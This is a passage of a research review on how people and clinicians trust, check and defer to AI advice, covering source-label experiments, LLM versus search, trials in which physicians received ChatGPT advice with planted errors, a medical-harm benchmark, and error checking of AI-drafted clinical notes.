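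Some participants also leaned the opposite way from the average. Those who distrusted medicine and felt able to manage their own health tended to rate the AI nurse, but not ChatGPT, as more competent. The correlation was weak (0.18), and Landrum and colleagues had not predicted it.

A label can affect only the people who notice it. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 German adults a short text about nutrition. Half were also shown a sentence, directly below the text, stating that ChatGPT had written it. This label changed neither their trust nor their intention to follow the text, but only 41.5% of those shown it could say afterwards that AI was the source. By contrast, Reis and colleagues excluded the 9% of participants in their second experiment who misremembered the source, and Landrum and colleagues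 excluded everyone who failed a similar check, so their results describe people who had taken in the label. On a real website, most readers may be more like Shekar's second group, who judged the text without knowing its source.

Professionals show a similar pattern. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians were about as accurate as chance at telling whether an expert or an AI had written psychological advice, but they rated advice higher when they believed an expert had written it. They may have favoured experts, or they may equally have assumed that the better answers came from experts. The experiments by Reis and Landrum avoid this problem by assigning the labels at random.

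### Which label lowers people's guard?

Reis, Landrum and König all used accurate advice. Readers who rate accurate advice lower because it is labeled as AI are underrating it, and we can't tell from their ratings whether they would have caught a mistake.

*Label Over Logic* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) did include mistakes, although in comments on news articles rather than medical advice. The researchers taught 505 people about logical fallacies and asked them to rate the logic of 32 comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. One of these argued that Nepalese people should go on fearing snakes because the tradition had saved many lives. A high score for a fallacious comment means that the reader missed the fallacy. Different groups read the same comments under different labels.

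| Stated author | Average rating for the logic of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No author stated | 2.40 |

Sound comments scored about 3.84 whatever the label, so the labels affected scores only when the reasoning was bad. People who thought a human had written the comments, with or without help, also finished in roughly 25 minutes instead of 28, which is about six seconds less per comment.

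The study by Nahar and colleagues is the most direct test so far of whether a label makes readers less critical. The "human" label did, while the AI label made readers no more critical than no label at all. Readers seem to have been critical by default and to have become less so when the label said "human". However, Nahar and colleagues had asked them to look for bad logic. A patient who wants to know whether to take a tablet with food is trying to get something done, and may not be critical by default.

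A proper test also has to separate the label from the writing. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) describes an experiment that combined different kinds of advice with correct and incorrect labels. Even when readers believed that all the advice came from AI, they found the experts' advice more readable and less misleading than the AI's. Correct labels had little effect. Shekar's readers, by contrast, preferred the AI's writing. Which writing people prefer therefore depends on how well the human experts write, and hurried replies on a medical forum are easy to improve on.

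### Aversion, appreciation and machines that should not err

Psychologists studied trust in computer advice before chatbots existed, and two well-known papers on it seem to contradict each other. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and make errors, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

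In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to make numerical estimates, such as a person's weight from a photograph, and then gave them advice. People moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from other people.

The two results are compatible if people expect machines not to make errors. They would trust an algorithm at first but judge it harshly after seeing it make a mistake they would forgive in a person. Logg's participants got advice without learning whether it was right, while Dietvorst's had seen the model make errors.

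Like Logg's participants, readers of a chatbot's medical answer usually have nobody to tell them whether it is right, and a convincing hallucination looks like any other sentence. Readers who expected chatbots not to err could easily become complacent. People may expect machines to be perfect at calculations, but they don't seem to expect it of medical advice. In the experiments by Reis and Landrum, the label "AI" lowered trust, when an expectation of perfection should have raised it. The students in Skitka's flight simulator also thought their aid was less reliable than it was.

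The type of task probably matters more. Nahar and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people often rate AI lower as a writer or news source, but may prefer it for decisions where it seems more capable. Medical advice falls between these cases. It involves facts and probabilities, but patients also want their own circumstances considered, and Reis and colleagues suggest that people doubt a machine will do this.

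Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest evidence on the other side. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) summarizes their study as finding that people followed AI advice over expert recommendations even when it contradicted clear evidence and left them and others worse off. This is overreliance in the full sense, because participants could see the contrary evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to AI. However, the study measured what people did, while most of the medical experiments measured what people said about advice to a fictional patient. People can describe a source as less trustworthy and still follow it when they have to decide.

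### Chatbots compared with search engines

Many people with a medical question would otherwise use a search engine, so ordinary search is another useful comparison. In the best-known experiment, which was about cars, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine running a delivery service and to choose between two SUVs (*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*). The better one had more cargo space for its length. Some participants had a search engine that returned links, and others had a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences. Each participant made five of these comparisons.

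For the fifth comparison, the researchers chose a car that the model tended to get wrong, the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model confused the car's seats-up and seats-down cargo space, which made the roomier SUV look smaller. The preprint *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) reports that 90 people took part in this experiment for a flat fee of $4, with no bonus for choosing well.

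People who used the LLM worked faster, made fewer but more complex queries, and enjoyed the task more. They chose about as accurately as the search group when the model was right, but many followed it when it was wrong. They had no easy way to notice its errors because it gave one answer, whereas search results show several sources, which may disagree. Asking again in the same words couldn't reveal an error either, because Spatharioti and colleagues had set the model to give the same reply every time.

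This is good evidence that replacing search with an LLM can lead people to worse decisions. It is weaker evidence that they became less watchful, because only the model made the error, so the search group had no reason to catch it. To compare watchfulness, a study would have to put the wrong cargo figure on a web page near the top of the search group's results and count how many people believed it.

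Later experiments counted visits to websites. In one, described in NIM's *How generative AI is transforming consumer decision making*, 1,503 Americans used either ChatGPT or Google to choose a smartphone or a theme park, and could also open other sites. Yazan and colleagues summarize an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues (2025) with the same design. The chatbot users visited fewer sites, but their choices were no worse.

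People can visit fewer pages without checking less. Someone using Google has to open a page to get an answer, so opening one page and believing it involves no checking, while a ChatGPT user who opens the same page to confirm an answer has checked it. The same problem affects an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in which people with access to AI consulted other sources less when answering medical questions and got fewer right. The people without AI needed those sources to answer the questions, since they had little else to go on. The AI users' lower accuracy does show that they would have benefited from looking further.

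However, in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), an experiment with a sample representative of the US population, stated trust was again lower on average for AI-generated search results than for traditional ones. People may trust chatbots less than Google and still open fewer pages when using them, because the answer is already there and looking further is extra work.

Yazan and colleagues studied how people check a chatbot's answers by using a browser extension to record every page that participants opened. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from the chatbot, which was wrong half the time. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer is the Champawat tigress of India and Nepal, but the chatbot sometimes answered "Anopheles mosquito", which is a group of species rather than a single animal.

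In the experiment, some people checked every answer and others checked none. Their existing opinion of chatbots was a better predictor of whether they checked than anything about the answer. If that is typical, few people check at close to the average rate, and a drop in the average may mean that a few people stopped checking altogether. The experiment did not include a human adviser, so it cannot show whether the people who never checked the chatbot's answers would have checked a librarian's.

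### An experiment on hospital and company chatbots

More and more people encounter AI that speaks officially for an organization, such as an airline's service chatbot, a hospital's assistant or an employer's help tool. Blanchard and colleagues point out that researchers have not yet compared these chatbots with search or human sources. An organization's name could plausibly raise or lower readers' trust. Patients may assume that a hospital has vetted its chatbot, especially if the hospital advertises it as reliable, or they may resent not getting a person.

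None of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compared high-risk topics with low-risk ones. We therefore do not know whether people are more careful when they ask a chatbot about medication than when they ask about parking. Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring skepticism, verification and reliance separately, and distinguishing attempts to check an answer from checks that find the error.

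A hospital could run the missing experiment with volunteers who prepare for an imaginary procedure. Each volunteer would receive ten replies on the hospital's website, some about parking and visiting hours, others about fasting and medicines. Two of the replies would contradict the hospital's official leaflet, which volunteers could open with one click. Volunteers would earn money for each correct decision.

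One group would see the replies under a nurse's name, another under the name of the hospital's chatbot, a third as extracts from a web page found by a search, and a fourth with no source. Within each group, half the volunteers would read a nurse's wording and half a chatbot's, with the same facts and the same two errors. This would separate the effect of the label from the effect of the wording, and it would include wrong human answers, which Shekar's experiment lacked.

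The website would record whether volunteers opened the leaflet, whether they reached the relevant passage, and what they decided. The researchers could measure doubt by asking how likely a reply was to contain a mistake. They should ask only some of the volunteers, because the question itself might prompt people to check.

About 360 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 30% in the share who open the leaflet for a given reply. Four groups would need about 1,440 people, slightly fewer than Landrum and colleagues recruited. Detecting whether the drop is larger for medicines than for parking would take more people.

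If volunteers checked the chatbot's replies less often than the nurse's, even though the text, errors and leaflet were the same, that would be evidence of reduced scrutiny. But equal checking would not rule out complacency, because complacency also depends on how often each source is wrong. Suppose that in real use the nurse is wrong in 1% of replies and the chatbot in 4%. Patients who check both equally often and equally well will miss four times as many errors per reply from the chatbot.

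## Physicians given wrong ChatGPT advice: two randomized trials

Patients often can't recognize a wrong diagnosis, but physicians should have a better chance. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues in Pakistan tested whether physicians would catch errors they had planted in ChatGPT's advice. They describe the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which later appeared in *NEJM AI*.

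### Errors in three of six cases

All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. The trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as errors trained doctors should be able to identify.

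*Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) describes the scoring rules. For each vignette, physicians name three possible diagnoses and list the findings that support and oppose each one. They then choose the most likely one and propose up to three next steps, such as tests. Each plausible diagnosis earns one point. The findings, the final choice and the next steps earn one point if partly correct and two if fully correct. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice the participants had received.

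| Average per case | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, the unadjusted drop in correct diagnoses on those cases was twice as large, about 29 points. Physicians given wrong advice would then have named the right diagnosis in about 62% of those cases, so they often avoided the error. Their reasoning scores also varied much more than the other group's, as one would expect if some physicians caught the errors and others accepted them entirely.

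NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If ChatGPT's errors did not affect the other 30%, they lowered the scores of the physicians who consulted it by about 41 points per flawed case.

### Lost help and added harm

Both groups had AI advice, so the difference between them combines two effects. Physicians with wrong advice missed the help that good advice would have given. The wrong advice may also have led them to worse answers than they would have reached alone. Only the second is harm in the usual sense, and measuring it requires a group without AI.

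On the same assumption as before, the average reasoning score in the flawed cases fell from about 85% to 62%. How much of that 23-point drop was harm depends on how well these physicians would have scored without AI, so the table splits the drop under three assumed scores.

| Assumed score without AI | Help lost | Harm from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 points | 18 points |
| 70% | 15 points | 8 points |
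| 60% | 25 points | −2 points |

In the last row, physicians score slightly higher with wrong advice than with none. This is possible because a recommendation with the wrong diagnosis can still list relevant findings and sensible tests, which earn points under these scoring rules.

An earlier trial in Pakistan did have a group without AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians trained to use AI averaged 42.6% with conventional resources and 71.4% when they could also use a language model. The baseline for the later trial remains unknown. If it were also 42.6%, even the flawed advice would have helped, but physicians with unmodified advice scored about 13 points higher in the later trial than physicians with AI had in the earlier one, so the cases, participants or grading probably differed.

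Other research suggests that some of the drop was harm from the wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation in which wrong AI recommendations made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

A group without AI is also useful because physicians may make the same mistake as the AI without seeing its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses, but in about half of the consultations the physician could not see its suggestions. The researchers planted no errors, so all the wrong suggestions came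 from the assistant itself.

When the assistant was wrong, physicians who could see its suggestion gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for those who could not. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, about two thirds of the matches that look like deference would have happened anyway, because a case that misleads a language model may mislead a doctor too. Overall, physicians' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, up from 62.3% without it. The gain would probably be smaller in an ordinary clinic, because the cases were deliberately difficult and the physicians without the assistant were not allowed to look anything up.

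Like Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, the trial by Qazi and colleagues scored answers and did not measure checking, so it does not show that physicians checked too little or that ChatGPT made them less careful than a colleague would have. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Physicians seem to have a general difficulty with confident wrong advice, which can mislead them as easily when it comes from AI as when it comes from a senior colleague.

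### How often real advice could cause severe harm

Real chatbots do not give clinically significant wrong advice in half of all cases. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that measures how often they give such advice, and the latest version covers models from 2026. Its 100 basic cases come from written questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. The researchers changed details to protect the patients, and wrote ten variants of each case without changing the right advice.

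Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. A 1 means that recommending the action could cause severe harm, and a 9 means that failing to recommend it could. An action counts in the severe category only if all three raters agree.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. Her skin turned blue, her blood pressure was unstable and she had a rash and shaking chills. She has recovered and wants her next dose in two weeks. In the stronger of two sample answers, GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. In the weaker one, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead cautiously, with three drugs beforehand, a slower infusion and vital-sign checks every 15 minutes. The weaker answer looks at least as careful as the other, and its detailed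 precautions could easily reassure a hurried reader.

The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 recent language models and four specialized clinical tools. The clinical tools, which search medical literature before they answer, had the lowest rates. Doing nothing had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions of something important. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Wu and colleagues also warn that the percentages are not rates of injury to real patients. Even so, the contrast with the trial in Pakistan is large. If about a fifth of the worst model's severe errors were in what it recommended, those errors would affect roughly 5% of cases.

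The type of error matters as much as its frequency. A missing test, like a gap in a drafted note, gives the reader nothing false to notice. An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews suggests how harmful such omissions could be. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI failed to mark, they found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study had few readers and a set with unusually many AI errors, but because it included unaided reading, it is stronger evidence of harm than a comparison of good and bad advice.

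### Are rare errors harder to catch?

Wu and colleagues argue that errors can be more dangerous when a system is usually accurate, because people trust it and stop looking for errors. This fits the earlier point from the flight simulators that people have less reason to check an aid with a good record. The trial in Pakistan may therefore understate how easily physicians miss a rare error, since catching one planted error would put them on guard for the next.

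On the other hand, rare errors have fewer chances to do damage. In the trial, wrong advice in half of the cases led to about 14 fewer correct diagnoses per 100. If advice were wrong in only 5% of cases and physicians caught the errors as often as they did in the trial, the loss would be about 1.4 diagnoses per 100. If they became so trusting that they never caught an error, each error would do about three times as much harm, but the loss would still be only about 4.5 per 100, or about a third of the loss in the trial.

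None of these experiments varied the error rate while keeping everything else the same, so we can only guess how quickly vigilance falls. The best evidence on AI's net effect comes from a randomized trial of breast screening in Sweden, which tested AI at its ordinary error rate on 105,934 women. Sánchez reports that radiologists using AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Any automation bias the AI caused did not cancel out this benefit. However, marking a suspicious spot is a narrower task than proposing a diagnosis, and the radiologist can inspect the spot immediately.

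### A traffic light for each recommendation

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to point out which recommendations deserve a second look, which would help if errors are rare. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six vignettes with optional advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers again planted errors in the advice for three of them. This time both groups could read the same flawed advice.

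One group also saw a display of ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, with a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. The ratings and lights were based on the average of ratings by three language models. Physicians with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be substantial or very small. Because the trial tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, the gain may have come from either one or the combination.

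According to the registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself. Each stated its confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above the benchmark accuracy but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

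Averaging the models' ratings can hide a serious disagreement. Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 80%. If the three models give ratings of 100%, 95% and 50%, the average is about 82% and the light is orange, although one model gave the advice only an even chance of being right. If the ratings are 85%, 80% and 70%, the average is 78% and the light is red, although no rating is especially low. It would probably be more useful to show physicians how much the models disagree.

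If sound advice gets a red light, a physician may reject it or spend time confirming it. If wrong advice gets a green light, the physician sees two automated signals that agree and has less reason than before to check further. The strict rule for green should make wrong green lights rare, but most sound advice will probably be orange as a result, along with any wrong advice that the raters find fairly convincing.

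The planted errors may have made the lights look more reliable than they would be in practice. The researchers changed what GPT-5.1 had written, so a model reading the altered advice had a good chance of disagreeing with it. When GPT-5.1 makes a mistake on its own, it may well rate that mistake as correct, and models from other companies may share the error. Wu and colleagues found that plans improved more when a different model reviewed them than when a model reviewed its own, but only by 2.6 points on average.

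Lights that work well in a trial could also become a nuisance in a clinic because errors are rarer there. If a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, a larger share of its red signals will be false alarms when fewer recommendations are wrong.

| Per 100 recommendations | Half are wrong, as in the trial | 4% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights | 45 | 12.8 |
| Red lights on wrong advice | 40 (89%) | 3.2 (25%) |
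| Wrong advice without a red light | 10 | 0.8 |

A red light from this imaginary system would nearly always mark a flawed recommendation in the trial, but in the clinic three out of four red lights would be false alarms, and physicians could reasonably start to ignore them. A trial with one flawed recommendation in 25 would test the display much better, though it would need far more cases. It should also report results separately for misleading lights, because an overall gain of 7.6 points could still include a loss in those cases.

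### Do experience and training protect?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experienced radiologists resist wrong advice better than beginners. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

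| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were nearly equal when the suggestions were right, so experience made a difference mainly when the suggestions were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were then correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still on fewer than half of the mammograms. As in the Pakistani trial, the gap between the columns reflects both the loss of help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. The radiologists also knew that their mistakes would not harm any patients.

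Experience gave stronger protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). In some scans, the AI had wrongly marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when they saw the false mark. The very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way. This shows that some experts can disregard a false alarm, but the study had too few readers to show that experts in general are immune.

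Less experienced physicians also have the most to gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease. At first, blood specialists clearly outperformed the others. After everyone had seen a language model's list of possible diagnoses, the groups no longer differed significantly. If a hospital reserved AI for experts, it would protect the junior doctors whom AI is most likely to mislead, but it would also deny them this help.

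It is less clear whether courses in AI protect physicians. Everyone in the Pakistani trial with GPT-4o had taken the 20-hour course, and planted errors still lowered their scores. But as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have done nothing or may have prevented a larger drop. The lesson on typical errors in Skitka's simulator experiments helped somewhat, so a moderate benefit is plausible. A course would be most likely to help if it let physicians practise on convincing wrong answers in their own specialty, because they cannot tell from general warnings about hallucination which answer to doubt.

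### When physicians leave good advice unused

Physicians can also do worse by giving AI too little weight. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. The researchers also replaced telltale terms with plain descriptions, such as a purple, red, lacy rash for "livedo reticularis".

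The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so a physician who submitted its answers unchanged would apparently have outscored most of the participants.

The scores alone suggest underreliance but do not prove it. When the researchers tested GPT-4 without physicians, they used a carefully developed prompt and included the whole vignette and the questions each time. Physicians wrote their own prompts, so some may have got worse answers. Others may have received the right diagnosis and rejected it because it contradicted their first impression. Goh and colleagues did not test which explanation was correct.

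Later trials found larger benefits. The table lists them beside the 2024 result, though their participants were different and, in Pakistan, the cases may have been too. The figures for Goh and colleagues are medians and the others are averages.

| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Earlier trial in Pakistan, all physicians trained | 42.6% | 71.4% | ≈83% |
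| Custom system, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Custom system, physician answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% |

The trial in Pakistan doesn't show that training caused the large improvement there, because both groups had taken the course. The physicians in Pakistan also started from a much lower score than the Americans, which left far more room for good advice to help.

The last two rows come from *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), which used the same vignettes as the 2024 trial. Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to assess each case separately from the physician, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and comment on each diagnosis. They attribute the improvement to this design, since the model alone did about as well as in the earlier trial. Familiarity with generative AI may also have helped, as about 39% of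 their participants used it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the 2024 trial.

Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered before seeing it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation first. Deference could explain both results. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so deferring to a model that scores 87% would raise a physician's score, whereas deferring to planted errors would lower it.

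Answering first also has a drawback, because the physician's answer can influence the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. A second opinion that repeats the first can make a physician more confident without adding any evidence. To prevent this, the software could generate its assessment before it receives the physician's answer and hide it until the physician has finished.

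In the group that answered first, the AI raised scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%. Nearly all of the decreases were a single point.

Wu and colleagues added a randomized study to their benchmark, in which 101 American generalist physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases. The physicians could not use AI for two cases, had a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two. Access to AI improved their plans, but even with stronger models, the plans still scored below those of leading models working alone. Physicians who used the chat window sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better.

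The chat transcripts, unlike the 2024 scores, show that GPT-5.4 often made appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans. If the physicians had added everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the advice they received. Some of the omissions may have been harmless, because many of the missing items concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might consider too obvious to write down.

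Adding every recommendation from GPT-5.4 would be a good rule on these cases, but the same rule would have been dangerous for the physicians in Pakistan because they would have copied every planted error. A physician needs some idea of how the model performs on similar cases before deciding how far to defer to it. The physician's own knowledge is most valuable where it differs from the model's. In the NOHARM study, the combined plans scored best because the physicians and GPT-5.4 had missed different things.

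## Clinical notes and letters drafted by AI: how much clinicians check

Clinicians who use generative AI most often use it to draft documents, as Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) note in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*. Checking a draft should be easier than judging diagnostic advice, because the clinician has usually met the patient and can look up the rest in the chart. But notes and letters are routine work, often finished in a hurry, and other clinicians act on them.

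### From conversation to signed record

In *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) describe how a consultation becomes a note:

1. A microphone records the conversation.
2. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript that shows who was speaking.
3. A language model drafts a note from the transcript, sometimes with information from the patient's existing record.
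4. The clinician reviews, edits and approves the draft.
5. The approved note goes into the record.

A discharge summary tells the patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. The model usually drafts it from the notes that staff wrote during the stay, not from a recording.

Errors can enter at the second step, transcription. Researchers measure them with the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Professional human transcribers have a rate of about 6%. O'Kane and colleagues report a test of ten systems on dictated orthodontic records, in which the best commercial product had a rate of 5.4% and an experimental system had a rate of 3.7%.

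Speech recognition can therefore match people on clear dictation, but an average does not show which words are wrong. One system in that test changed the time a patient should wear a facemask (an orthodontic appliance) from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Some systems also inserted text that nobody had spoken. Real consultations are harder to transcribe because they are noisy and involve several speakers. Systems often misrecognize or drop sounds like "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's only answer to a question. Error rates are also higher for Black patients than for white patients, and for non-native speakers of English. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the patients' organization Healthwatch England found in August 2026 that scribes were still making these errors.

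An AI scribe can produce a false note even from a perfect transcript. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a study by Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one test scenario, the clinician suggested a thumb spica, a rigid splint, and then decided on a wrist brace instead. The scribe's note recorded that the patient had received the spica. A note also has to omit some of the consultation, and someone who reads only the note cannot see what was left out.

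### What staff at a Romanian hospital reported

Between January and March 2026, Stoiacovici and colleagues surveyed 126 physicians, nurses and public health specialists at a large hospital in Timișoara. Fifty-six of them used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, for documentation at least once a week. They used it mostly for referral letters, discharge letters and discharge summaries.

These 56 people said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Thirty-six of them (64.3%) had come across at least one clinically relevant error, meaning one that could have affected a patient's care or safety if left in the text.

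Suppose a line-by-line check catches 80% of errors, as in the hypothetical office described earlier, and errors are equally common in all drafts. About 44% of errors would then reach the record, 30% from drafts that nobody checked closely and 14% from drafts that somebody did. The real figure could be lower, because staff may skim the drafts they don't check closely, or save their close reading for the riskiest ones. Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that their survey cannot show whether staff are choosing sensibly in this way or being complacent.

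The 64.3% is not an error rate. If users noticed an error in only one draft in 100, about 63% of them would have noticed at least one after 100 drafts.

People who trusted the output more tended to check less of it. The correlation (ρ) was −0.31, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means the ranking by trust is the exact reverse of the ranking by checking. With only 56 people, the true value could plausibly lie between −0.53 and −0.06. Trust could reduce checking, or less checking could increase trust, since people who check less see fewer errors.

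Users who had found a clinically relevant error said they checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for users who had not. Finding an error may have made them more careful, or they may have found errors because they were already checking more.

The users showed plenty of skepticism about AI but less verification of its output. Their average trust score was 44 out of 100, and 73% worried about factual errors, close to the 77% among people who did not use AI regularly.

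The survey covered one hospital, and the analysis included only 40% of the people invited. The 70.3% figure is self-reported, and people may overstate how careful they are. "Line by line" is also ambiguous, because someone can read every line of a letter without comparing any of it with the chart.

Stoiacovici and colleagues also did not ask how closely the same people check a letter drafted by a junior colleague, so their survey does not show that people check AI drafts less closely than human ones.

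### What clinicians change in the drafts

Answers varied more in *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British family doctors who currently use AI scribes. About 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documents, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Researchers do not have to rely on doctors' own estimates, because software can record edits directly.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 physicians in California who used an AI scribe for two months in 2024. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed 9% of the words in the median note and left 14.9% of notes unedited. Editing varied widely between physicians, with one changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%.

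Clinicians can read a note carefully and leave it unedited because they find nothing to fix. The physicians also assessed 356 drafts for quality and found no problem in 68% of them. They still edited 85% of the notes for which there were data, which suggests that many of their changes had nothing to do with errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians correcting names, doses and test details, but also turning long paragraphs into lists and moving text between headings.

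If the unedited notes had problems as often as the assessed drafts, about 5% of all notes would have entered the record unedited and with a problem. The true share is probably lower, since good drafts need less editing. Edited notes can also contain errors, because a physician can rewrite half of a note and still leave a wrong dose in the other half.

Clinicians seem to rely less on AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting sent 919 replies and started 58% of them from the AI's draft. Only about a quarter of all the replies used more than a tenth of the suggested text. One draft told a patient recovering from norovirus to wait up to three weeks before sending a stool sample. The clinician advised four weeks instead and explained what would happen if the result was high.

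*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used AI-drafted replies and nearly always had to edit them. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians, which found that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch.

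Editing data do not show how many errors clinicians miss. Measuring that requires drafts with known errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts that found one invention, a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians who worked from this draft removed the false statement, and the least experienced one left it in. This is encouraging, but a treatment that nobody gave may be easier to notice than a slightly wrong dose.

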